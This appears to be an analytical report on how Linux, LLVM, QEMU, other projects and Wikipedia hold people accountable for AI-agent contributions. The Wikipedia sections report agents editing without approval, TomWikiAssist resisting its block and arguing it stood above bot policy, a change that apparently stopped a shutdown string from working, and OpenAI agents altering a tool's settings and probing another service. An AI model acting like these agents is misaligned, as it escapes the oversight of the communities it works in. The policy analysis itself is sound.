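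### The end of the "Assisted-by" tag

The Linux 7.0 rules also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model they had used. This tag disclosed the use of AI but didn't change who was responsible for the patch. In a July 2026 mailing-list message, Corbet recalled two reasons for it. Developers could find the patches a model had helped to write if a court ruling went against that model, or if it turned out to be prone to some type of security flaw. He couldn't say whether the tag would prove useful for either purpose.

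Contributors and maintainers disliked the tag. In the discussion of a change to the rule, Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. Christian Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complained that naming models gave companies free advertising, and proposed the shorter "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet accepted the proposal, although without model names the tag could no longer serve either of the purposes he had described.

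Another proposal that month would have removed the requirement altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that he wanted to know when a patch needed the kind of review he gave to LLM output. If contributors lied when he asked, he said, "that's on them". In a separate discussion of the shorter tag, Stoakes quoted Babka's argument that nobody could enforce disclosure because people could deny using AI. Hildenbrand found the tag of little help in daily work because he still didn't know how contributors had used an LLM on tagged patches, or whether they had used one on untagged patches.

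The figures supported the critics. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors were using LLMs. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. At the October 2026 summit, Corbet told his colleagues to enforce the requirement or drop it, and they agreed to drop it.

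The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the tag, and Kroah-Hartman now supported the change. Developers had not merged it by 16 October, when Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) appeared. By early November, the published documentation no longer required the tag. Maintainers still want to know how people made their patches. The suggestion at the summit was to explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the kernel's permanent change history.

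Torvalds dismissed Laurent Pinchart's argument for a replacement rule, sarcastically suggesting a ban on compilers as well. He insisted that what mattered was whether developers understood their code. The duty to sign off remains, and dropping the tag makes little difference to who answers for a patch, because the tag named software, which nobody can question or punish.

### What a careless sign-off costs

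The DCO sets no penalty for a false statement and contains no promise to pay for losses. The owner of stolen code can sue the contributor who submitted it, whether or not the contributor signed. A company that relied on a false certificate might try to sue for misrepresentation, but there is no well-known case of this over a kernel patch. In practice, maintainers impose the sanctions, which can include rejecting the patch, treating the sender's later work with suspicion, or refusing that later work.

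These sanctions matter much more to someone whose job is getting code into the kernel than to a stranger. Corbet has described a newcomer who submitted a large number of machine-generated patches for the memory-management documentation, then never replied when reviewers asked sharp questions. He pointed out that in the past, someone who had produced that many pages would have cared enough to defend them. Work that takes an agent a few minutes is easy to abandon, and in this case only the reviewers lost time.

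Maintainers are now using AI to save some of that time. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel has a review bot called Sashiko, and that the developer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to run several leading models on each patch. This may help maintainers reject bad patches faster, but it doesn't penalize the people who send them.

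### The University of Minnesota affair

Sign-off had already failed a similar test before agents could write useful patches. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to show that an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by hiding them in small, plausible fixes. In August 2020 they sent kernel maintainers a handful of patches under invented names and signed them off with those names.

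The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of elected kernel developers, investigated the following year and found that reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches. They did so by looking at the code. The sign-offs didn't help, because an invented name looks just like a newcomer's. Developers learned who had sent the patches only because the researchers wrote a paper about them.

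In April 2021 a student from the same group sent more poor patches, this time from a university address. The university later explained that they came from a new bug-finding tool and had nothing to do with the earlier experiment. Kroah-Hartman thought they were another trick, announced that he would refuse all contributions from the university, and began removing its earlier ones. The computer science department suspended the research within a day. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

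The ban worked because the university was easy to find, couldn't come back under another name, and had a lot to lose. Banning the two invented contributors would have achieved nothing. The university's other staff and students wanted to keep contributing, which put pressure on the department, and the department had authority over the researchers. Shavell's case for making third parties liable rests on the same combination of having something at stake and having control over the people who cause the harm.

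The ban also hurt people who had done nothing wrong and created a lot of work for the kernel's developers, who went back over 435 changes from people at the university, including some changes that were years old. The great majority were sound, and 39 needed fixing. An operator with many agents could leave far more changes to review, with no university to help.

### Known but not verified

By using false names, the researchers broke a rule that the kernel still has in a looser form. Under its guide to submitting patches, contributors must sign with "a known identity (sorry, no anonymous contributions.)". Until 2023 the guide required a real name and excluded pseudonyms. Torvalds changed the wording, explaining that the project had always accepted nicknames and that the purpose of the rule was to make signers contactable.

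Nobody checks contributors' identity documents. A name becomes known through years of patches, arguments on mailing lists and perhaps meetings at conferences, and for established contributors this probably works better than a document check would. Someone who has signed with the same name for ten years has a reputation to protect, even if their legal name is different.

The rule is much weaker for a first patch, when the maintainers don't know the contributor. An operator could give an agent an ordinary human name and an email account, tell it to sign off, and let it build a history. That would break the rules on AI and perhaps the identity rule, but the maintainers would see only a polite newcomer. The operator would be in much the same position as the Minnesota researchers in August 2020, but would not be publishing a paper that revealed the deception.

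### Whom the rule deters

Suppose again that reviewing an agent's work for a month costs $400. For a professional kernel developer, the maintainers' trust might be worth $50,000 in future employment. That developer has reason to review the work if skipping the review carries more than a 0.8% chance of exposure and a ban. Their name is on every patch, colleagues know where they work, and the record is permanent, so the real chance is probably well above that. The sign-off also makes them easier to punish, because a developer who signed for code without reading it cannot plausibly blame the agent.

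A stranger who is banned after contributing from a new email address might lose $5 worth of time setting up another one. Even a certain ban gives that person no financial reason to review anything, and a stricter certificate would not change this.

The kernel relies on its maintainers to reject bad patches from strangers like this. A rejection does the sender almost no harm, though, so it can still be worth sending a hundred patches in the hope that maintainers accept five. The maintainers then have to deal with the other ninety-five. They can reduce that work by giving priority to people they know, or people someone they know will vouch for, as Torvalds's chain of trust already encourages. But this makes it harder for newcomers who wrote and understood their own patches to get started.

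## LLVM, QEMU and others: required review, bans and vouching

The kernel's sign-off began as a record of where code came from, but many other projects wrote their AI rules mainly to protect reviewers' time. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions), has required contributors to review all AI output since January 2026. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software written for another, refused AI-generated code until December 2026. Some projects now turn contributors away unless an existing member will vouch for them.

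### LLVM's human in the loop

LLVM's AI Tool Use Policy lets contributors use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The policy covers design proposals, bug reports and comments as well as code. Contributors must also label work that contains a lot of generated material, to help reviewers rather than to track which parts of LLVM came from AI.

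The commit *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* introduced LLVM's requirement that every contribution have a human author "attesting to the value of that contribution". It cites an increase in nuisance contributions written with LLMs over 2025 as the reason. LLVM's Project Council accepted the proposal after finding broad support for it.

This attestation goes further than the Developer Certificate of Origin, which concerns the right to submit code. Nobody can honestly vouch for the value of a patch they haven't read. But value is a matter of opinion, so it is harder to catch somebody in a lie about it, since a contributor who recommends a worthless patch may just have poor judgement.

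The policy also bans agents that act in LLVM's online spaces without human approval, such as the @claude agent on GitHub. Automated review tools may not post comments that no human has checked, but an opt-in tool that keeps a human in the loop is acceptable. The policy forbids any use of AI on tasks labelled "good first issue", which maintainers set aside so that newcomers can learn the code. MJ Rathbun's pull request to matplotlib would have broken both the ban on unapproved agents and the rule on good first issues.

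LLVM calls a contribution "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, when reviewing and merging it takes more work than it is worth to the project. A 600-line patch that removes a rare warning and takes a maintainer four hours to check would be extractive even if it worked. Maintainers used to review such patches anyway, because anyone who took the trouble to write one might become a regular contributor. A patch written by an agent is not evidence that anyone took that trouble. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) describes the same change in the Rust programming language project, where polished work no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it.

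A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks LLVM's policy pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why the change is worth reviewing. The maintainer can add an "extractive" label to warn other reviewers. If the contributor doesn't make the change smaller or more useful, the maintainer asks the moderators to lock the conversation, which is the last step in a written procedure that doesn't include a ban.

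In a September 2025 discussion on QEMU's mailing list, a developer complained that 80% of LLVM's draft had nothing to do with AI and only restated what any contributor should do. That generality seems to be an advantage, because a maintainer can ask why a patch deserves four hours of review without first proving that a model wrote it.

### The bot that LLVM exempted

LLVM has approved one exception, the Bazel-fixer bot. Bazel is a tool for building software, and its build files list the dependencies between parts of the code. The bot keeps these files up to date using LLMs and dwyu, a program that checks dependencies.

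The policy does not name anyone who answers for the bot. Contributors ordinarily answer for their own changes, but the exemption removes the requirement for a human contributor to review each one. Those responsible could include the people who proposed the bot, whoever runs it, and the council that approved it. If the bot has its own machine account, GitHub's terms make the account's owner responsible. A maintainer who merges one of the bot's changes might also share the blame.

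The omission matters less here than it would with a stranger's agent. The bot has a narrow job, mistakes in build files often show up quickly as build failures, and the council knows who made the proposal. Still, the council's advance permission is different from someone vouching for each change or agreeing to deal with the damage. LLVM intends to judge future exceptions by whether they help the project or take up maintainers' time. It could also require each proposal to name a person who must respond when the bot goes wrong.

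### QEMU's ban and how it ended

QEMU's developers based their ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin. According to QEMU's *Code provenance*, contributors must fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, but nobody can be sure of that status for a model's output. Models often train on code under restrictive licences, and even open-source licences can conflict with QEMU's own. The commit that introduced the ban, QEMU's *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, concluded that it was "not considered credible" for a contributor to certify such code under the certificate's clause (b) or (c). Maintainers would decline any patch they knew or suspected contained AI output. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging.

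This reading is stricter than the certificate's wording, since clause (b) is limited to what the contributor knows. Daniel Berrangé drafted the ban. When a colleague revived it in June 2025, he told QEMU's mailing list that Berrangé had held it back out of concern that it went too far in interpreting the certificate. The colleague thought the text was basically fine and added that it is easier to relax a policy than to tighten it.

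QEMU started relaxing its ban on AI-generated contributions within a year. In May, Bonzini (2026) argued in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions* that better tools had made a total ban harder to justify, and that projects accepting AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. He did not think careful review could solve the copyright problem, so his proposal allowed AI only where QEMU could easily remove the code later, such as in tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything larger needed a maintainer's agreement in advance.

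Peter Maydell pointed out a flaw in that last provision. He argued that each maintainer could reasonably waive the limits if they existed to save maintainers work, but not if they existed to contain the damage from copied code, because one maintainer would then be accepting a risk for the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that a model was unlikely to have copied it.

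OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes the rules that replaced QEMU's total ban in December. QEMU now accepts some AI-generated code if contributors mark it with an "AI-used-for:" line and take responsibility for it. Developers have postponed a decision on large changes because they haven't reached a consensus. Only a human may send pull requests, open issues, post comments or write to maintainers, so an operator still cannot leave an agent to submit code. People may use AI to correct the grammar of their own messages but not to write them.

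Other projects have loosened or tightened their rules. Libreboot, which makes free start-up firmware for computers, replaced its total ban in November with a policy of reducing AI contributions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). Two days after that report, the office suite LibreOffice announced tighter rules. A developer of the mapping program QGIS proposed a strict ban in the autumn. On 11 November, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, and QEMU was still among them. The compiler project GCC chose a rule close to the kernel's. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, a human who understands the change must submit it, and only a human may sign off or decide to include it.

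### Ready-made policies

Smaller projects can copy one of the four policies on the website AI Contribution Policies instead of writing one. "AI Allowed" accepts AI-written code and text, including submissions from agents, if they follow the project's usual guidelines. "AI Disallowed" forbids any AI assistance. "Human Voice" permits generated code, but contributors must understand it and write their own messages.

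The fourth template, AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), dated 18 September, lets contributors use any tools on their own machines but forbids them to mention doing so. Maintainers may automatically close a submission that discloses AI use. Contributors affirm that they wrote the submission themselves, tested it, understand every part of it, and will answer reviewers in their own words. The template bars agents, and maintainers can close anything they believe is AI generated, because "Suspicion is enough." They do not have to explain the closure, and the template includes an advance apology for mistakes.

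A contributor who used a model heavily might struggle to affirm "You wrote it yourself", even though the same policy doesn't restrict their tools. The sensible reading is that contributors must make the work their own before submitting it. LLVM's rule is similar, but LLVM asks for a label so that reviewers know what to look for, while this template treats a label as an excuse.

"AI Allowed" specifies the least about responsibility. Its summary doesn't require a human author or require anyone to take ownership. A project that adopts it with no other rule on responsibility would have to rely on GitHub's terms and the general law to find someone who answers for an agent's code.

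### Vouching for newcomers

In February 2026, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which trusted people decide who may contribute to a project. Unvouched users cannot contribute to projects that adopt it (Willison, 2026, *7th February 2026*). A contributor can vouch for someone by commenting on a GitHub issue or discussion, or "denounce" them to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that Vouch stores the results in a simple list, and that projects can combine their lists to see whether others already trust a newcomer.

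The kernel's chain of trust applies to each patch separately, whereas in Vouch a member vouches for a person once, before seeing most of that person's work. The member does not certify any code and faces no automatic penalty if the newcomer turns out to be running an unsupervised agent. A project could add a penalty, for instance by taking away the right to vouch from members who use it carelessly. Members would then have a reason to find out whom they were admitting.

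A banned operator cannot get around Vouch by opening a new account, because new accounts start with no access. The drawback is that honest newcomers also start without access. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, notes that some of QEMU's long-term developers first arrived with a single small fix. Saunders (2026), in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, reports that some projects have closed public contributions altogether and become "invite-only" clubs, a step LibreOffice hopes never to take.

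### How many agent pull requests projects accept

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Researchers mostly study a curated set of 33,596 from 2,807 projects that each have at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of these, nearly two-thirds, and Claude Code wrote 459.

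The acceptance rate for agents' pull requests depends heavily on which ones researchers count. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars and found that maintainers had merged 6,774, or 61%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot agent. But Copilot's rate was 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences. Copilot's records in that sample cover 11 weeks from May 2025, so they describe much weaker agents than today's.

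*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had rejected 1,497 of 3,225 bug-fix pull requests from agents, or 46%, excluding those from Codex. Bad code only partly explains why such requests are rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier study in which researchers examined rejected pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they broke builds or tests.

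People who stay involved seem to do better. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, just over half of those without further changes. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* notes that projects merged such pull requests less often than ones the same people had written themselves. That comparison is more informative than the raw merge rate because it holds the person and the project constant.

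Projects also accept an agent's work more often when they have merged its work before. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects accepted 37% of agents' fixes for slow software when they had never seen the agent before, 51% when they had merged one to four of its pull requests, and 70% after twenty or more. Maintainers may learn to trust an agent, or its operators may learn what the project wants. Projects that like agents may also simply attract more of their work.

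These rates help determine whether contributions are extractive in LLVM's sense. If a maintainer spends the same time on every pull request, each merged one must be worth the time of at least 2.7 reviews to justify reading them all when 37% are accepted, and at least 1.4 reviews when 70% are.

### Disclosure and detection

AIDev cannot show how often people disclose their use of AI, because it identifies agents through bot accounts, labels that agent platforms add, and commit metadata. These traces are missing when a developer copies an agent's patch into an ordinary commit or an operator deletes them. None of the AIDev studies measures compliance with a ban either, because anyone who breaks one has good reason to remove the traces.

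Few kernel changes carried a disclosure tag, although one maintainer thought most contributors were using LLMs, which suggests that many people didn't disclose their use. This doesn't give a disclosure rate, because the tags were counted per change and the maintainer was estimating the share of contributors. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied how projects are adapting their contribution guidelines to AI. Guidelines show what projects ask for, which may differ from what contributors do.

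Maintainers' anecdotes suggest that AI-written submissions are getting harder to detect. Bennée writes that worthless AI reports have become more plausible, and that QEMU's developers have debated how much effort to spend on them, given the risk of missing a real bug. One account raised 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Its speed showed that it was automated, but an operator could easily tell an agent to slow down. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included its own test program, and Bennée still couldn't tell whether the bug was critical. A kernel maintainer also failed to spot the origin of Sasha Levin's patch. These anecdotes don't establish an error rate. Researchers could measure one by giving reviewers a mix of patches whose origins had been recorded and asking them to pick out the AI-written ones.

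Under a rule like "Suspicion is enough," the share of closures that are mistakes depends on the maintainer's error rates and on how many pull requests come from AI. Suppose a maintainer spots 80% of AI-written pull requests and wrongly suspects 10% of human ones. If half of 100 pull requests come from AI, the maintainer closes 40 of those and 5 human ones, so one closure in nine is a mistake. If only 10 come from AI, the maintainer closes 8 of them and 9 human ones, so 9 of the 17 closures are mistakes.

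### Do bans punish the candid?

Under a ban, a project refuses code from contributors who admit to using a model but may merge the same code from those who don't mention it. Honest people therefore stay away or learn to keep quiet, and reviewers lose information that would have helped them. QEMU's ban was especially exposed to this problem because a copied function creates the same legal risk whether or not the contributor mentions the model. The ban kept out copied code only when the contributor admitted to using a model or a reviewer suspected it.

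Defenders can reply that a rule is useful even if many people get away with breaking it. A maintainer can cite the rule and quickly close a pull request containing a careless AI patch, when they might otherwise have to explain what is wrong with it and then argue with a contributor whose agent can keep producing replies. Rules may also influence people who would never have been caught. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that the point of these policies is to shape social norms.

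The reply is convincing about rules in general but less so about bans. LLVM's maintainers also have a standard response to paste in, and they can use it without refusing a contributor who disclosed a model's help and checked the result carefully. For a project that mainly wants to save reviewers' time, required review achieves most of what a ban does and gives people less reason to lie. A ban makes more sense where human review doesn't address the worry, as with copyright, or where members want to work on software that people wrote, though it still depends on contributors being honest.

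### What an operator stands to lose

LLVM's procedure carries only light penalties. A stranger whose agent sends an unreviewed patch gets a standard reply and perhaps a locked conversation, a much smaller loss than the $400 that a month of supervision costs in the earlier example. The rule is a stronger deterrent for people with a reputation in the project, as at the kernel.

Refusals could still deter operators who want their code merged, but only if almost every attempt fails. Suppose a pull request costs an operator $1 to produce and a merged one is worth $20 to them as something to show employers. At the 37% acceptance rate for agents new to a project, each attempt is worth $7.40 on average. The operator would lose money only if maintainers accepted fewer than 5%. Refusals have even less effect on someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who expected them.

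Vouching gives a stranger something to lose. If earning a project's trust takes ten hours of work that the operator values at $40 an hour, being denounced costs them $400. That equals the cost of supervision, so the threat would deter them only if the project were certain to catch them. If five projects share a list and the operator would have to earn back trust in each, the loss rises to $2,000, and a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter them. Sharing lists also makes mistakes more harmful. A newcomer whom one maintainer wrongly suspects of using AI could lose access to all five projects, even though the other four never looked at the code.

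## Wikipedia: approval before an automated account may edit

Wikipedia's volunteers usually can't block an agent's work before it appears, as maintainers of the kernel or LLVM can by declining to merge it. Anyone may edit most articles, and changes appear as soon as they are saved, with other editors checking them afterwards. Bots (programs that edit automatically) have worked on the English Wikipedia since 2002, and its editors require operators to get approval before running one. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles without that approval.

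### Getting a bot approved

Under the 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator first creates a separate account for the bot, normally with a name that shows it is automated. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's Wikipedia account. It doesn't have to give the operator's legal name, and many editors use pseudonyms. As at the kernel, the process relies on a known identity, so applicants should be editors in good standing who have experience with the kind of task the bot will do.

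The operator then files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. The request should link to discussion showing that the community wants the task done. Anyone can comment or ask questions, and the Bot Approvals Group decides. Its members are volunteers with technical skills whom the community has approved.

A member of the group typically allows a short trial and sets its limits. The bot has to run slowly enough for people to review its edits, and the operator must check them and repair any mistakes. The group can then approve the task, decline it or extend the trial. Approval covers only the task in the request, and a completely new task usually needs a new request.

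Once the group approves, an editor with special rights gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag marks the account as automated and, by default, hides its edits from the list of recent changes. Approved bots therefore get less scrutiny than newcomers, which is sensible only because the group has already examined them.

The operator must answer queries about the bot promptly and repair any damage it causes for as long as it runs. Operators should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. That rule addresses kernel developer David Hildenbrand's worry that contributors would let their AI tools answer his questions.

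The request, the trial and the group's decision all come before the bot can do much harm. Afterwards, the duties to respond and repair apply, and any administrator can block an unapproved bot without further process. Under the policy, the operator may also face sanctions. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, since you can get in trouble for driving without one "even if your driving skills are fine". Wikipedia's procedure partly serves the purpose of a driving test, which is meant to keep bad drivers off the road, and partly that of Chan and colleagues' licence plate, which helps the police find a car's owner after a crash.

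However, an account can edit without the flag, so an operator can start without applying, and other editors then have to notice. In a noticeboard discussion on Wikipedia (2024), one editor reported an account that seemed to be running a bot without approval and asked what to do. Another replied the next day that it looked like an easy case for a block.

### The articles and the block

TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March. The Wikipedian's newsletter article *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, describes the agent's new article on Long Bets as good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged the problem on 6 March.

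The agent soon disclosed that it ran on Anthropic's Claude model and on OpenClaw, the same software as the matplotlib agent. It added a notice to its user page that included the words "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing". This gave editors little to rely on, because an attestation has to come from someone who can be held to it. Wikipedia can block an account, but it can't hold software accountable for a false statement.

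The account lacked the required bot approval and had violated a November 2025 guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using LLMs to generate new articles from scratch. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked the account.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. Blocked accounts can normally still write on their own talk page, and the agent answered at length. It also gave its operator's full name, which, according to The Wikipedian, nobody had asked for.

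In *The Interrogation*, a blog post of 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) called its block "fair" because it had been editing at scale and had not filed for approval, though The Wikipedian puts its pace closer to a human editor's. According to the post, when the blocking editor asked whether "Bryan" had told it to edit Wikipedia, the agent replied that he had set a general direction and it had picked the articles itself. It added that he had not reviewed the edits before they went live and learned about them the same way the editors did. If that is accurate, the agent was deployed without supervision.

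The agent also argued that it should be allowed to edit outside the bot policy because an AI agent is different from, and more than, a bot. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) reported this in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. But however clever the software is, the policy defines a bot as something that, once launched, can be assumed to need no further human decisions. An agent that chooses its own subjects fits that definition at least as well as a script that fixes links.

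### Was it an attack to ask who ran it?

An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent complained on its own talk page, accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and of harassment for trying to disable it. It also argued that requests for its operator's identity amounted to an attack on a private individual. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. An administrator then took away its access to the talk page. The agent continued on its blog, where it left out the complaint, and on Moltbook, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

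The agent's claim about privacy is mostly wrong. Under the procedure, the operator should have identified his account on the bot's user page before the first article appeared, so editors were asking for something he should already have given them. The agent itself had also published his name. But the bot policy entitles editors to know only the operator's Wikipedia account. According to the agent, one editor also asked for his GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. That request is harder to defend, because Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against revealing users' real identities.

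Editors had a name, but the software that supplied it might have invented it, and investigating it could itself break the rule. It was also unclear whether anyone was responsible for the disclosure, and whether it mattered if the name was right. The approval procedure avoids this difficulty by having operators declare the link between the automated account and their own.

The editor whom the agent had accused looked through the public record of code changes on GitHub to find out why the string had stopped working, and found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. If the change was meant to protect the agent from the string, the operator had reacted to a block by making the agent harder to stop. The bot policy, by contrast, recommends in some circumstances giving other editors a way to switch a bot off, for instance through a page that the bot checks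 before acting.

### The operator's account

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which sells AI-powered financial modelling. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which relied on reporting by the news site 404 Media. This agrees with the agent's own account that it worked from a general direction, without review.

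Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy lists an interview with Jacobs whose title has him saying "I was surprised how upset some people got". Gizmodo and other outlets presented the blog posts as the agent's own protest, but readers can't tell from the posts alone whether a person prompted them.

Some editors wondered whether the agent was a hoax. Another replied that this wouldn't change what they should do, since they would treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. Shambaugh had reached a similar view about the attack on him. This is clearly right for a block, because an administrator only has to decide whether the account should keep editing.

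The operator in this case was known and talked to the press, unlike the one in the matplotlib incident, whom nobody could name. Yet all the sanctions that The Wikipedian describes applied to the account, which was blocked first from editing articles and then from editing its talk page. As a volunteer encyclopedia, Wikipedia has few other ways to penalize an operator who doesn't depend on it.

### The ban on AI-written text

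On 20 March, editors adopted a broader guideline against using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. The November guideline had covered only new articles. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Editors seek consensus in such discussions, so the exact tally matters less than in an election.

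There are two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing, and use some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Neither exception covers an agent left to write on its own.

Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the guideline and had also blocked TomWikiAssist. Lebleu told Reporters' Lab that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and can cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor, even one using an LLM. Editors had previously disagreed about how far to restrict AI. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Lebleu said that "holdouts of cautious optimism" had turned to genuine worry. The veteran editor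 David Lovett thought the new rule wasn't strict enough.

The guideline restricts text, while the bot policy restricts who or what may edit without supervision. An agent that only repaired broken links would probably comply with the guideline but would still need approval under the bot policy. If the agent wrote paragraphs, it would break the guideline even if its operator had completed the approval application carefully.

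Wikipedia has since added more ways to catch AI text. In September 2026, its edit filter began to look for citations that may have come from a chatbot, and its visual editor began to warn people who paste in text with traces of one. These tools are aimed mainly at people who copy and paste, and an agent that sends edits straight to Wikipedia's servers would not see the warning. According to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but he did not trust AI enough to let it edit directly.

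### What an application would have caught

If Jacobs had applied, his request would have had to describe the task precisely, and no one can test or approve "contribute to articles you find interesting". Under the bot policy, unsupervised bots also should not normally make changes that depend on context. Its examples include correcting spelling and grammar, because a program can't reliably tell a mistake from a quotation or an unusual name. Today's models are far better at this than older bots, but writing a whole article takes much more judgement than correcting its punctuation.

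The group can make exceptions. Bots have long been able to revert vandalism without supervision, provided the community accepts how often they wrongly undo good edits. Some AI agents could be approved the same way. An operator could ask to run one on a single narrow task, and editors could count its errors in a trial and decide whether to accept the result. TomWikiAssist had no narrow task and no trial, so editors had no error rate to accept. The group would almost certainly have turned it down without anyone needing to judge the quality of the article on Long Bets.

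A refusal might also have taught the operator how to proceed. Wikipedia's essay for unsuccessful applicants, *Not ready to be a bot operator*, says they are welcome to reapply with more experience and suggests trying bots that need no approval. The policy exempts some bots from approval, such as one that edits only its operator's own user pages. Jacobs could have run much of his experiment there without bothering anyone.

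It's much less clear that the group could cope if many people applied. Suppose, using invented figures, that its volunteers have 20 hours a week between them and a full review takes four hours, so they can handle five requests. If 100 operators apply each week and 95 are plainly unsuitable, the quick refusals that the policy allows would take nearly 16 hours at ten minutes each. The volunteers would then have time to review only one of the five serious applications, and the queue would grow by four every week. Agents might also dispute their refusals, as TomWikiAssist did its block, which would take up more of the volunteers' time.

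The wider community has little time to spare. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that LLM-related reports were overwhelming people even before the March decision. In April, The Signpost (2026) reported a new drop in the number of active administrators, the users with the power to block. A fee or a limit on applications from new accounts would protect the group's time, but either would also deter the inexperienced but well-meaning people Wikipedia needs as future editors.

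### Agents that never apply

TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it admitted it was an AI agent. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It used residential proxies, which make traffic hard to trace by routing it through household internet connections. When challenged, it stopped responding without revealing its operator, and an administrator blocked it.

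In a long discussion about agents that began in February, some editors argued that the existing rule on bot-like editing already covered them. Others pointed out that editors have traditionally spotted bots by their speed, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. Both groups seem right. The rule applies to slow agents, but the volunteers who enforce it may never find them.

Large companies can also bypass the approval procedure without trying to hide. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had found activity on its sites that it believed came from OpenAI's agents. *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026) reports that almost all the agents' edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, away from the articles. However, some agents changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch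 data from other sites through it. Others tried and failed to break into a note-taking service.

Most of the burden seems to have come from traffic. The agents made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to a data service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Even if OpenAI had sought bot approval, it would have done little to limit the traffic, because approval covers logged actions such as edits, not reading. The English Wikipedia's policy separately forbids bots to download large parts of the site page by page, but here too someone has to detect them.

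### What the operator risked

For TomWikiAssist, the first two terms of the deterrence test were about as high as possible. The public learned who the operator was, and administrators blocked the account within days. But the account was new, so Jacobs could replace it as easily as a stranger banned from the kernel can replace an email address. Banning him personally would hardly have made supervision worth the effort unless he wanted to edit Wikipedia himself. The press coverage may have hurt him more, although an executive at an AI company could even welcome some of that attention.

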